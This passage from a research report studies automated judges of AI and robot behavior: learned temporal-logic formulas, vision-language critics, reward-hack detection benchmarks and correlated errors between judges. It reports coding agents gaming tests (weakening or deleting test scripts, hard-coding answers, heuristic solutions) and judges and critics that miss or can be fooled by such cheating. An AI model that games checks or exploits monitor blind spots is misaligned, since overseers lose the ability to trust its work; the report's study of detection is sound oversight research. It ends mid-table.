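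The relocation claim is strongest here, at least in its qualitative reading. The smaller of these classifiers has 13.8 million parameters, and nobody could tell by reading them that it depends on the agents' reasoning. Inspecting the classifiers that Jiang and colleagues trained on successful shortcuts would not reveal that they label failed cheating as innocent either. The researchers found these faults by removing part of the input or testing against a different label, but they had to suspect each fault before they could design the test for it.

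### Learning a formula that people can read

Some methods learn from labelled behaviors but return a temporal-logic formula. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as finding the smallest formula satisfied by every trace in a given set of wanted traces and by no trace in a given set of unwanted ones. A formula's size is the number of operators and propositions in it, counting repeats.

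Their tool, BOLT, builds formulas in order of size and keeps only one from each group that gives identical results on the traces. There are too many formulas to go much beyond size 8, so BOLT then uses "and" and "or" to combine the ones it has. On a benchmark of over 15,000 tasks, it was more than 100 times faster than earlier tools in 70% of cases, and its formulas were as small or smaller in 98%. These figures don't measure whether the formulas express what anyone wanted.

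Suppose the delivery log records "docked", which is true while the robot is at its dock, and "blocked", which is true while it stands in front of an exit. Every run starts in the mailroom. In the wanted examples the robot goes to its dock after the delivery, and in the unwanted ones it parks at the exit and stays there. The author wants the learner to find G ¬blocked, which has size 3. The learner returns F docked instead, because it also separates the examples and has size 2.

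The formula F docked wrongly rejects a robot that waits beside the desk and wrongly accepts one that blocks the exit for an hour before going home. A classifier trained on the same examples could make the same mistakes, but the formula is only two symbols long, so its author has a good chance of noticing that it doesn't mention exits.

Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, provide examples from an actual learner. They generated traces from known formulas, altered some of the recorded values to imitate faulty sensors, and tried to recover the formulas. One of these was a rule for air conditioning:

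G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC)

X means "at the next step", so whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on one step later. In three of four tests, their method returned

G(AC → occupied),

which requires the room to be occupied whenever the air conditioning is on. The implication is backwards and the temperature has disappeared. A system that never turns on the air conditioning would satisfy it. Anyone who knows the purpose of the rule can see this from the formula. In the fourth test, however, the method returned ((F occupied U AC) → AC) → G AC, and few people could say what that allows. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary.

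So a reader can spot an error in a learned formula that they would miss in a classifier, but only if the formula is short and they read it well, which the capture-the-flag players often failed to do.

A formula learner depends on its propositions as much as a classifier depends on its features. If the log records only "delivered" and "red", A and B produce the same trace. Once a labeller accepts A and rejects B, that trace belongs to both P and N, and no formula can separate A from B. This failure is useful because the author can infer from it that a proposition is missing. A classifier with the same gap would give both behaviors the same score. But the conflict appears only if the sample includes a throw and the labeller objects to it.

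## The case for language-model critics

A classifier has no basis for flagging a run that ends in front of an emergency exit if its training data included no such runs. The training data of a general language model very likely includes fire regulations, complaints about couriers and advice on packing glassware. Defenders of language-model critics argue that such a model already contains much information about what people object to. An author can show it a run and ask what is wrong, without anyone on the project first listing the objections or collecting examples of them.

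Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Success is not Enough*, make this argument for household robots. A robot asked to hand someone a pair of scissors may hold out the blades, and one asked to open a cabinet may pull so hard that it strains the hinge. Both satisfy the instruction. Guan and colleagues think nobody could write down every such fault in advance, because the range of household tasks is unlimited. They want a language model to judge what they call style, meaning the common preferences that a successful run can still violate. They don't claim that the model can check whether a plan is correct, and they leave that to other software. In this report's terms, a solver checks whether a behavior is in S, and the critic looks for members of S \ I.

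### From a recording to a verdict

A critic works in four steps. Software turns the run into text or images, a prompt tells the model what to do with them, the model writes an answer, and a rule turns the answer into a flag or a pass.

The first step can already lose B, C and D. The simplest text version of a delivery contains only the propositions that the parcel reached the desk and that the robot stayed out of the red zone. That text is the same for all five behaviors. A fuller log might include the robot's stopping position, (14.2, 3.0), but this helps only if the model also has a floor plan with the exits marked. If a person instead wrote "the robot parked in front of the emergency exit", the model would have everything it needs, but only because the writer had noticed the exit.

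Video avoids the need for a writer, but many critics receive a limited number of still frames. Guan and colleagues used up to 30 per video, which they found enough for short tasks. In a two-minute delivery, 30 evenly spaced frames are four seconds apart. If the parcel is in the air for 0.6 seconds, there is a 15% chance (0.6/4) that a frame shows it there. Otherwise the frames show the robot holding the parcel some way from the desk, and then the parcel on the desk. The model may or may not infer a throw from that.

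The trolley in C stays where the robot pushed it, so several frames should show it if the camera covers that part of the corridor. The model still has to compare frames and recognize the markings on the floor. D is visible only if the exit is in view and the recording continues after the parcel is on the desk.

Guan and colleagues prompted the model to "identify any undesirable, potentially harmful, or risky behaviors". Their prompt also included the robot's instruction and two sample answers, one with objections and one without. Asking only whether the parcel had arrived safely would direct the model's attention away from the trolley and the exit.

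The last step is to choose a threshold for flagging a run. Guan and colleagues flag a run if the model raises any objection. Other critics give a score or a probability. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) has models classify situations as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, so anyone who uses such a critic has to decide whether "potentially unsafe" should stop the robot.

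### GPT-4V and the household robots

To test the idea, Guan and colleagues collected 175 videos of 51 tasks and arranged them into 114 test cases. Each case has two videos in which the task succeeds but something unwanted happens, one video of the task done properly, a list of the unwanted events, and a written account of the bad video. For safety and convenience, a person performed most of the "robot" behavior with a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot's gripper.

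The main critic was GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model, as of January 2024. On the bad videos, it identified 69% of the listed events, and 62% of its objections were valid. People checked the objections by hand to credit the model with real faults missing from the list.

For a model with no training on this task, 69% is impressive. But GPT-4V also objected to 94% of the good videos, almost always because of something that hadn't happened. It objected to 93% of the bad ones, so whether it objected gave no information about whether a video was good.

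The model's values rarely caused errors in its objections. The researchers found that 116 of its 262 objections to bad videos referred to events that weren't in the video, and only two were misjudgments of an event that did occur. In one of these two, the model objected that the robot had let go of the scissors above a table, although the person already had a firm grip on them.

Two further experiments support the same conclusion. In the first, GPT-4, the text-only model, received the written accounts instead of the videos, and it located and explained the unwanted behavior in 110 of the 114 cases. Guan and colleagues caution that the writers had already selected what mattered. One writer, for example, mentioned that the robot bumped a pot of eggs a few inches towards the edge of the table. If the writer hadn't noticed this, GPT-4 would have had no evidence of the unwanted behavior.

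In the second experiment, people told GPT-4V which of the events it had named were not in the video, and the model could then revise its answer. Precision rose from 62% to 98%, while recall fell to 63%, mainly because the model deleted objections that contained an error. It passed 98% of the good videos and still flagged 78% of the bad ones.

Applying these rates to the earlier batch of 1,000 deliveries, 20 of them unwanted, would give the following results. Guan and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which could take only 16 images.

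| Critic | Unwanted runs flagged (of 20) | Wanted runs flagged (of 980) | Unwanted share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V alone | 19 | 920 | 2.3% |
| GPT-4V, with people checking the events | 16 | 17 | 0.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro alone | 9 | 275 | 1.6% |

Without a judge, the unwanted share was 2.0%. So if the relocation claim means that a judge leaves as much error as before, it fits GPT-4V alone but not the assisted version. Even with assistance, only about 48% of the flagged runs would be unwanted. Precision was 98% in the study because every video there contained something wrong.

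The assisted version also needs somebody to watch the video, but that person only has to say whether a named event took place, not whether it was bad or what else might have been wrong. Guan and colleagues hope that specialized vision software, depth cameras or force sensors could do this instead. The result probably looks better than it would in practice, because the feedback from people was perfect. For the delivery robot, the log may already contain the answers. The critic is still needed to suggest that the trolley being in the red zone might matter, but the trolley's recorded position shows whether it is there.

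Guan and colleagues also passed the critic's objections to a language model that was writing the motion program for a real robot arm. After one objection, the model revised the program so that the arm turned the scissors round before handing them over. It took about five rounds to get the arm to pick up bread without squashing it. In another task, the critic flagged sauce dripping on the counter but didn't mention that the robot had failed to let the spoon drip over the jar first. The model changed the spoon's route, but the sauce kept dripping.

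### What newer models see

Unwanted successes are still common in newer robots. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, and found that 38–56% of successful runs in one set of simulated kitchen tasks violated a safety rule. The benchmark used formal rules rather than a critic to check the runs, but a critic's flags would be much more reliable at such high base rates. If 40% of deliveries were unwanted, about 97% of the runs flagged by the assisted GPT-4V would be unwanted, instead of 48%.

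Many tests of current vision-language models measure only whether the model can tell if a robot succeeded, which is a narrower question than the one Guan and colleagues studied. The results still matter, because a critic that can't see whether a gripper is touching a cup can't object to how it touches the cup. For *FailBench* (2026), Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model classifies correctly.

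The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved. They performed close to chance when it depended on physical contact, and none exceeded 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly tasks. They also tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear, the opposite of GPT-4V's tendency. For the delivery robot, this suggests that C is easier to catch than B if the available frames distinguish the throw only by how the parcel landed on the desk.

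Models also have trouble with small visual differences. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026), Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues showed models two frames and asked which was closer to completing the task. Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time on eight simulated kitchen tasks, where guessing would score 50%. A much smaller model reached 93.6% after training on labelled successes and failures of the robot being judged. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that general models have seen few failures because public robot videos mostly show robots succeeding. If they are right, the defenders' argument has a gap, because a model can learn a lot about what people dislike without learning much about what it looks like when a robot does it.

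Trained critics aren't better in general, though. FailBench included five models that their developers had trained to detect robot failures. All five scored below every general model except the smallest, and below the models they were built from. Training seems to help on the robots and tasks it covers, or on similar ones, and to hurt performance elsewhere. An author with a new robot and no labels is better off with a general model.

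More recent models do better on at least some questions. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, asked three of them whether a robot was getting closer to its goal or further from it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.7 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol were right on 87–95% of the clips in which the robot got closer and 78–89% of those in which it got further away. But about four in five of the clips in which it got closer came from the start of an attempt, and hardly any of the others did, so a model could do well by recognizing beginnings. Zhao and Yang also played the clips backwards, which should reverse the answer. The three models were right in both directions on 62–79% of the clips in which the robot got further away. Adding a line of text about the robot's progress to the frames could also change the models' verdicts.

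A good overall score can hide a kind of behavior that a critic hardly recognizes at all. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, tested Robometer, a model built to score robot videos, on a robot that was supposed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its AUC for telling successes from failures was 0.850. When the failures were runs in which the robot opened a different drawer, the AUC was 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is a weighted average,

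AUC = λ × AUC(wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) × AUC(other failures),

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. Here λ was about 17%, which implies an AUC of about 0.91 for the other failures, most of which made little progress. Opening the wrong drawer looks much like success, and so does throwing a parcel onto the right desk. (Training a robot to please this critic made wrong drawers more frequent, a problem for a later section.)

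### One run at a time or several together

Language-model critics can read a coding agent's whole run as text, so missing frames are not an issue. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a collection of 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent. In 268 of them the agent cheats, for instance by weakening a test until it passes. An AI model wrote the conversations, and three software engineers checked them.

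In earlier benchmarks such as EvilGenie, judges looked at one run at a time. Deshpande and colleagues compared this with showing a model up to ten runs together and asking which ones stood out. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single runs and 63% on groups.

Deshpande and colleagues calculated the 63% by averaging the F1 score for cheating runs with the F1 score for honest ones, although the paper sometimes describes it as the share of cheating that the model detected. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number. With TRACE's mix of runs, tossing a coin would score about 50% and judging every run honest would score about 33%, so 45% on single runs is very poor. One cause of low scores was excessive caution. Claude Opus 4.5 made no false accusations on single runs but missed most of the cheating.

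Comparison probably helps because it shows the model what ordinary work looks like. A delivery that ends at the exit is easier to notice alongside nine that end at the dock. If so, comparison should fail when most of the runs share a fault, and the models did get worse as the proportion of cheating in a group rose. A solver that always picks the fastest plan might produce ten throws out of ten, so none would stand out.

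Guan and colleagues found that when GPT-4V was given one good and one bad video, it picked the good one 96% of the time, making it far more accurate than when it judged single videos. But when both videos were good or both were bad, it almost always rated one as perfect and the other as flawed. So a comparison may identify the better of two behaviors without showing whether either is acceptable.

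In TRACE, the models' descriptions of cheating usually matched the correct category when the agent had tampered with tests, but much less often for cheating that depends on the purpose of a task, such as padding code with comments to make it look thorough. The second kind is closer to what an intent oracle has to find.

Deshpande and colleagues then examined some of the models' mistakes. When the user had missed the cheating and accepted the work, the models often treated that as a reason to pass it. They did the same when the agent had been open about its shortcut. In other cases they identified the code as bad but attributed this to ordinary poor engineering, even with a more explicit prompt.

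### Critics that know what to look for

The critics above received a broad request. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than PICK, shows what happens when the prompt names the fault. The researchers gave seven AI agents small prediction problems, each with a planted shortcut that raises the score on a public test but not on hidden data. In one problem, the same devices appear in the training data and the public test, so a program can look up a device's usual value instead of predicting it.

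Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then decided whether each agent's final program had cheated. Their prompt defined cheating and listed the planted shortcuts, and they also saw how the program had scored on the hidden data. The judges agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

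Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.872, which is high.

The judges' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.52 on one of the three problems. The labels in that problem are random, so a legitimate program's expected accuracy is at most 50%, and a higher score on the public test is either luck or overfitting. The judges agreed on 86.4% of the runs, but Claude flagged 12% of them and GPT-5.4 flagged 21%, and two judges flagging runs at random at those rates would agree about 72% of the time. At least one judge flagged 96 runs, and both flagged 41 of those.

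The researchers explain that the judges applied different thresholds for noise. The judges had to say whether there was a gap between public and hidden performance, but the prompt didn't specify how large a gap counts. The smallest version of the problem has 20 public test cases, and a program that guesses will get at least 12 of them right about a quarter of the time. Each model therefore had to decide for itself whether 60% on such a test was suspicious. Behavior E raises the same difficulty, since "late" has no definite meaning without a deadline.

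People also labelled 31 runs chosen to be difficult. Excluding the unclear runs left 25, and each judge matched the human label on 19 of them. When the judges agreed with each other, they matched the human label on 18 of 23 runs, so people sometimes disagreed with a verdict the judges shared. The judges are presumably more accurate on ordinary runs. The flagged programs had much larger gaps between public and hidden scores, but the judges had seen those scores, so the gaps don't independently confirm the verdicts.

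No study here compared critics with and without a list of faults on the same runs, so the effect of the list is hard to isolate.

| Study | What the prompt names as unwanted | What the critic sees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Anything undesirable, harmful or risky | Up to 30 frames | Found 69% of unwanted events, but objected to 94% of good videos |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Cheating in general, with four examples | The conversation, alone or among others | Best F1 of 45% alone and 63% in groups |
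| *BAITBENCH* | Cheating in general and the planted shortcuts | The run, the program and its hidden scores | Judges agreed on 93.6% of runs and each matched people on 19 of 25 hard ones |

The evidence a model sees may matter as much as its prompt. The model in *BenchShield* had no access to the grading program's code and missed 65% of the exploits. The judge in BAITBENCH has a much easier task because it can see hidden scores, but nothing comparable exists for a blocked exit.

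A critic given a list of things to check can also miss what the list leaves out. If the delivery author's prompt asks about throwing and moving furniture, the critic should catch B and C, but a rule about impact speed and another about trolleys would catch them too. The reason to use a general model was that it might raise D without being asked, and an author loses part of that advantage with each instruction to concentrate on something else.

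### The prompt as a specification

The prompt is a new specification written in English, and whoever writes it can make the same mistakes as whoever wrote the formula. In BAITBENCH, the agents' instructions prohibited using the answers in the public test for anything except official scoring. On the problem with random labels, agents often used those answers to choose between candidate programs. But under the judges' prompt, misconduct along the way didn't count as cheating unless it affected the submitted program. The judges flagged only 16% of runs on this problem, against 73% and 83% on the other two. Enforcing the agents' own instructions would presumably have produced a much higher figure. The researchers chose their definition openly and it is defensible, but the verdicts depend on it.

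Anyone can read that sentence in the prompt and disagree with it, which they can't do with the inside of a classifier. But part of a critic's standard comes from its training and can't be inspected this way. In the study by Guan and colleagues, GPT-4V passed 6% of the good videos and Gemini passed 72% when given the same kind of prompt. Some of the difference may come from the number of frames, but the prompt's wording clearly doesn't determine which runs a critic accepts. Those runs can change when the developer replaces the model, even if nobody edits the prompt.

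A formula, by comparison, has a fixed meaning. F delivered ∧ G ¬red accepts exactly the same runs as ¬(G ¬delivered ∨ F red), and software can prove it. Two prompts with the same meaning are not guaranteed to get the same judgments from a language model. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), Jeung, Yoon and colleagues took 2,390 recordings of real robots and reworded each task in about nine ways. One task was "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl", and one rewording began "After picking radish". A model scored the same recording 1 out of 5 with one of these wordings and 5 out of 5 with the other.

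They counted scores of 1 and 2 as failure and 4 and 5 as success. They then measured how often a recording received both verdicts, and how often a single rewording changed the verdict given under the original wording. The ranges cover three types of rewording, from swapping synonyms to describing the goal instead of the action.

| Model | Recordings that received both verdicts | Rewordings that changed the verdict |
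|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 15–30% | 4–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5–16% | 1–5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27–33% | 10–14% |
| RoboReward-8B, trained to score robots | 3–11% | 1–4% |

The first column looks worse because one contradiction among nine wordings is enough to count. Still, an author who writes only one prompt can't tell which verdicts another wording would have changed. RoboReward-8B was steadier, but the recordings came from a benchmark by its own developers. Across FailBench's wider range of sources, its balanced accuracy was only 0.62. Verdicts can also change when the same prompt is repeated. When Deshpande and colleagues ran each model three times, its verdicts agreed about 90% of the time.

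The qualitative reading of the relocation claim therefore holds for much of what a critic does. A critic's errors come partly from its prompt, which people can read, and partly from its training, which nobody on the project designed or can inspect. An author can test for these errors by rewording the prompt and by running the critic on deliveries whose correct verdicts are already known, though the second test only covers faults that somebody thought to include.

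General knowledge also doesn't include the details of a particular author's situation. A critic that flags throwing a parcel as unwanted is wrong for an author who sends cushions, though it would be right for one who sends glassware. The author sending cushions can add "the parcel contains cushions" to the prompt, but only after realizing that the critic needs this information.

However, the critic doesn't have to give the final verdict. Guan and colleagues describe its purpose as finding considerations that people have overlooked, which could then become explicit requirements. PICK could choose between formulas but couldn't detect that "thrown" was missing from all of them. If a critic reviews ten deliveries and flags a throw, a squeaking wheel and a blocked exit, it has suggested three propositions. The author can check the log to see whether each event happened, dismiss the wheel, and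 write a rule for each of the other two. False alarms are a minor problem at this stage because the author reads a short list of objections once instead of responding to an alarm on every run.

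## Do the judges miss the same behaviors as the author?

A judge that misses only one in ten unwanted behaviors overall can still approve most of the unwanted behaviors that satisfy the formula. The author failed to exclude these behaviors, often because they are hard to think of. If they are also hard for the judge to recognize, most of the judge's misses will be among them.

### The chance that both miss

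Take everything the delivery robot could do that its author would reject, including behaviors that F delivered ∧ G ¬red already excludes, such as driving through the red zone. Let a be the share of these behaviors that the formula accepts, and b the share that the judge would pass. If ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of miss, the share that gets past both is

ab + ρ√(a(1−a)b(1−b)).

The first term is the answer if the misses are independent, and the second is the covariance of the misses. Each miss is a yes-or-no event, so the standard deviations are √(a(1−a)) and √(b(1−b)), and the covariance is ρ times their product.

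If a and b are both 10%, the probability that the author and the judge both miss an unwanted behavior is 1% + 9% × ρ. The author needs to know what share of their own misses the judge also misses, which is this probability divided by a. The last column of the table applies that share to the earlier batch of 1,000 deliveries, in which 20 unwanted behaviors satisfied the specification.

| ρ | Share that gets past both | Author's misses that the judge also misses | Unwanted behaviors left, out of 20 |
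|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 11 |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 20 |

On a benchmark of unwanted behaviors in general, the judge would have a recall of 90% in all three rows, but in the second row it catches fewer than half of the behaviors the author needs it to catch.

The correlation can also be slightly negative. At about −0.11 in this example, the judge catches every unwanted behavior the formula allows. So an author choosing a judge should consider which behaviors it misses as well as how many.

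### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this question in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. Some advocates also wanted to use a second version as a test oracle, accepting any output on which the two versions agreed. Both ideas depend on the versions rarely failing on the same inputs.

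In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared every result with that of a reference program already tested on several million cases.

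The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs, eight programs failed. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict about 126 inputs with two or more failures. The observed number is about 100 standard deviations higher.

One shared mistake concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points. If the points are on a line, the angle is 180 degrees when that point lies between the others and 0 degrees when it doesn't. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry, not the specification. An earlier project had already tested the specification, and Knight and Leveson had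 revised it. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that a better development process would have given a different result. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Students working casually wrote poor programs | The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than the critics had published for any of their own experiments |
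| 200 acceptance tests were too few | The students had already tested their programs, and a longer acceptance test might have removed the faults under study |
| The task was too small to allow real diversity | The critics' own program was also small by industry standards, and its 64-page specification dictated algorithms, which left less room for diversity |
| The critics' experiment found few shared faults | The critics had counted faults but hadn't tested whether failures were independent |

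The last reply matters most here, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. Knight and Leveson found that many of the faults behind simultaneous failures seemed unrelated, and some were in completely different parts of the programs. Similarly, a judge could miss the same behaviors as the author without making the same mistake.

The best answer to the critics was a second experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. A group led by NASA, which included one of the critics, tested 20 programs whose developers had used a method close to the critics' own. Knight and Leveson say the experiment reached the same conclusion as theirs. But both experiments used small programs, and Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other applications. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental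 Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

Voting still helped a lot. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a group of three voting together failed on about 40. Based on the individual rates, the groups would have failed on about one if failures were independent, so shared failures removed much of the expected benefit.

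### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. Five agent systems, working in three programming languages, produced 48 programs that passed the 200-test screen. Two or more of these programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

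Using a different agent reduced shared failures only a little. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 55% of those from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of those from the same agent.

The most common mistake was again geometric. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain the points if they form a long, flat triangle. The specification was clear about this requirement but less clear about how to measure certain angles, which caused a smaller group of shared failures.

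Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but about 68% of the groups never failed, and the rest failed about 416 times each on average. No group failed more than 419 times, so nearly all of the failing groups must have contained two programs with the same large fault. Voting eliminated that fault if only one program in the group had it, but had no effect on it if two did.

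### Mistakes that language models share

A language-model critic can make the same mistakes as other models, even though it doesn't write a program. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of questions, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

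Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the rest. But if the model under test gives that answer, its judge may accept it for the same reason. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared companies and similar designs.

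Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They studied 130 models. Their measure of similarity has the same form as the chance-corrected kappa described earlier, but uses the probability each model gives to every answer.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and some of the correlation remained after controlling for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. They don't claim that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows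 how to make a model less similar to its judge without changing its abilities.

These studies mostly measure whether two models give the same answer. The formula requires the correlation between their errors, which Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured directly in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Each judge chose between two responses, one of which the researchers knew was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

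The errors of smaller models were less correlated. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges from five open-weight models, each with two kinds of prompt, and found an average correlation of 0.21. They estimate how many independent judges would provide the same amount of statistical evidence as n correlated ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is about 3.5 for ten judges with ρ = 0.21. The correlation between the most capable models and the smaller ones was only 0.07.

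Adding judges therefore helps less than one might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. Weaker models can bring a vote below the best model's score even without shared errors, but here the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

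People may be more independent of one another than models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reported an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. However, the human figure comes from earlier research, and surprising events raise the correlation by making every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

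### One model drafts and another judges

Suppose one language model, the drafter, turns the author's request into a formula, and another, the judge, checks the result. The figures from Hossain and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what the judge would miss. The estimate assumes that the drafter chooses between two options and gets 8% of its choices wrong. If the judge makes the same wrong choice, it passes the error.

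| Judge | Judge's error rate | ρ | Drafter's errors that the judge misses | Drafter's correct choices that the judge disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical independent judge | 8% | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| Another highly capable model | 8% | 0.56 | 60% | 4% |
| Small open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 45% | 33% |

The small model catches more of the drafter's errors than the capable one, although it is wrong four times as often. But it also disputes a third of the correct choices, so an author who uses it needs a way to settle many disputes.

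The 60% estimate is probably too pessimistic for specifications. In *Verus-SpecGym*, GPT-5.3-Codex missed only 26% of the errors that tests had exposed in its own specifications. A judge reading a finished specification may detect a flaw that it would have introduced when writing one.

An author can measure the correlation for a particular drafter and judge, but only with correct labels. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges on a small trusted set of examples, and their methods for handling shared errors needed about 100. Comparing only the judges' votes can mislead. In one experiment, they changed the correct answers so that judges with a common bias were wrong together more often. The majority vote became less reliable, yet the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the judges look more independent.

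A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and decision models, another kind of automatic judge. One possible explanation it gives is that the human raters followed unstated conventions. That would be a serious problem for an intent oracle, because replacing the drafter or the judge wouldn't supply missing information, such as the fact that the parcel contains glass.

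### Four checks on the same programs

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared several kinds of judge on the same submissions. The benchmark, first released in November 2025 and revised in May 2026, contains 154 difficult programming problems. A later section covers the nine problems with faulty or overly strict tests, and the results here concern the other 145.

The coding agents Codex (OpenAI), Claude Code (Anthropic) and Gemini CLI (Google) each attempted every problem. Each worked in a folder with the problem, some test cases and the script that ran them. It could edit any of these files, so it could cheat by storing the expected answers or changing the tests. Gabor and colleagues also looked for heuristic solutions, which work for many inputs but don't solve the general problem. One example is a program that works out the answer for small inputs and always returns 0 for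 large ones.

| Check | What it examines | Result on the 145 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | The program's output on up to ten tests that the agent never saw | Flagged nine submissions that had passed the visible tests, four of them legitimate, and passed three heuristic solutions |
| File-edit detection | Changes to the test files | Flagged only submissions by Gemini, all with correct programs |
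| GPT-5 as judge | The problem and the final program | One false alarm and no known miss on submissions by Codex and Claude Code |
| Human review | Chiefly submissions that another check had flagged | Decided which flags were right |

Claude Code produced the three heuristic solutions that passed every held-out test. In this report's terms, they are unwanted behaviors that satisfy a second specification as well as the first. The held-out tests were chosen at random from the same collection as the visible ones, so inputs that the collection covered poorly were likely to be missing from both. SpecBench's tests of combined features reduce this problem.

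GPT-5 had different evidence because it read the program. A rule that returns 0 for every large input is easy to see in the code, even if no test includes a large input whose correct answer isn't 0. GPT-5 raised one false alarm, when it mistook a legitimate program with an adjustable setting for a heuristic. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made no known errors on these problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases of cheating.

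File-edit detection caught changes to the test script that the other methods didn't check for. Gemini deleted the script in five or six cases (the paper gives both numbers), always after its program had passed. In another case it changed the script and removed the time limit, but the program it submitted was correct under the original script too. These behaviors might not bother an author who only wants a working program, but they would bother one who needs the test files.

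Gabor and colleagues conclude that language-model judges are highly effective on clear cases and that held-out tests add little. The comparison supports this for short competition programs, but it is based on very few examples. They count 12 cases of cheating among the 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code, and their breakdown implies that only four or five were on the 145 problems. A judge that misses 45% of cheating would still have about a 5% chance of catching five cases out of five. They also expect cheating to be harder to detect in larger programs with more complex aims, and cite other researchers who had less success using such judges on those programs.

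### Misses that nobody flagged

The phrase "no known miss" has another weakness. People reviewed 27 cases, mostly ones that a language model or another automatic check had flagged. Gabor and colleagues spot-checked some of the others and assumed the rest were legitimate. A bad program that passed every check therefore probably counts as good in the results.

Shared misses make this problem worse. Suppose there are 100 unwanted behaviors, two judges each miss 20, and people review only what at least one judge flagged. Each judge's true recall is 80%, but the study measures recall against only the unwanted behaviors that the reviewers saw.

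| ρ | Behaviors both judges miss | Behaviors the reviewers see | Measured recall of each judge |
|---|---|---|---|
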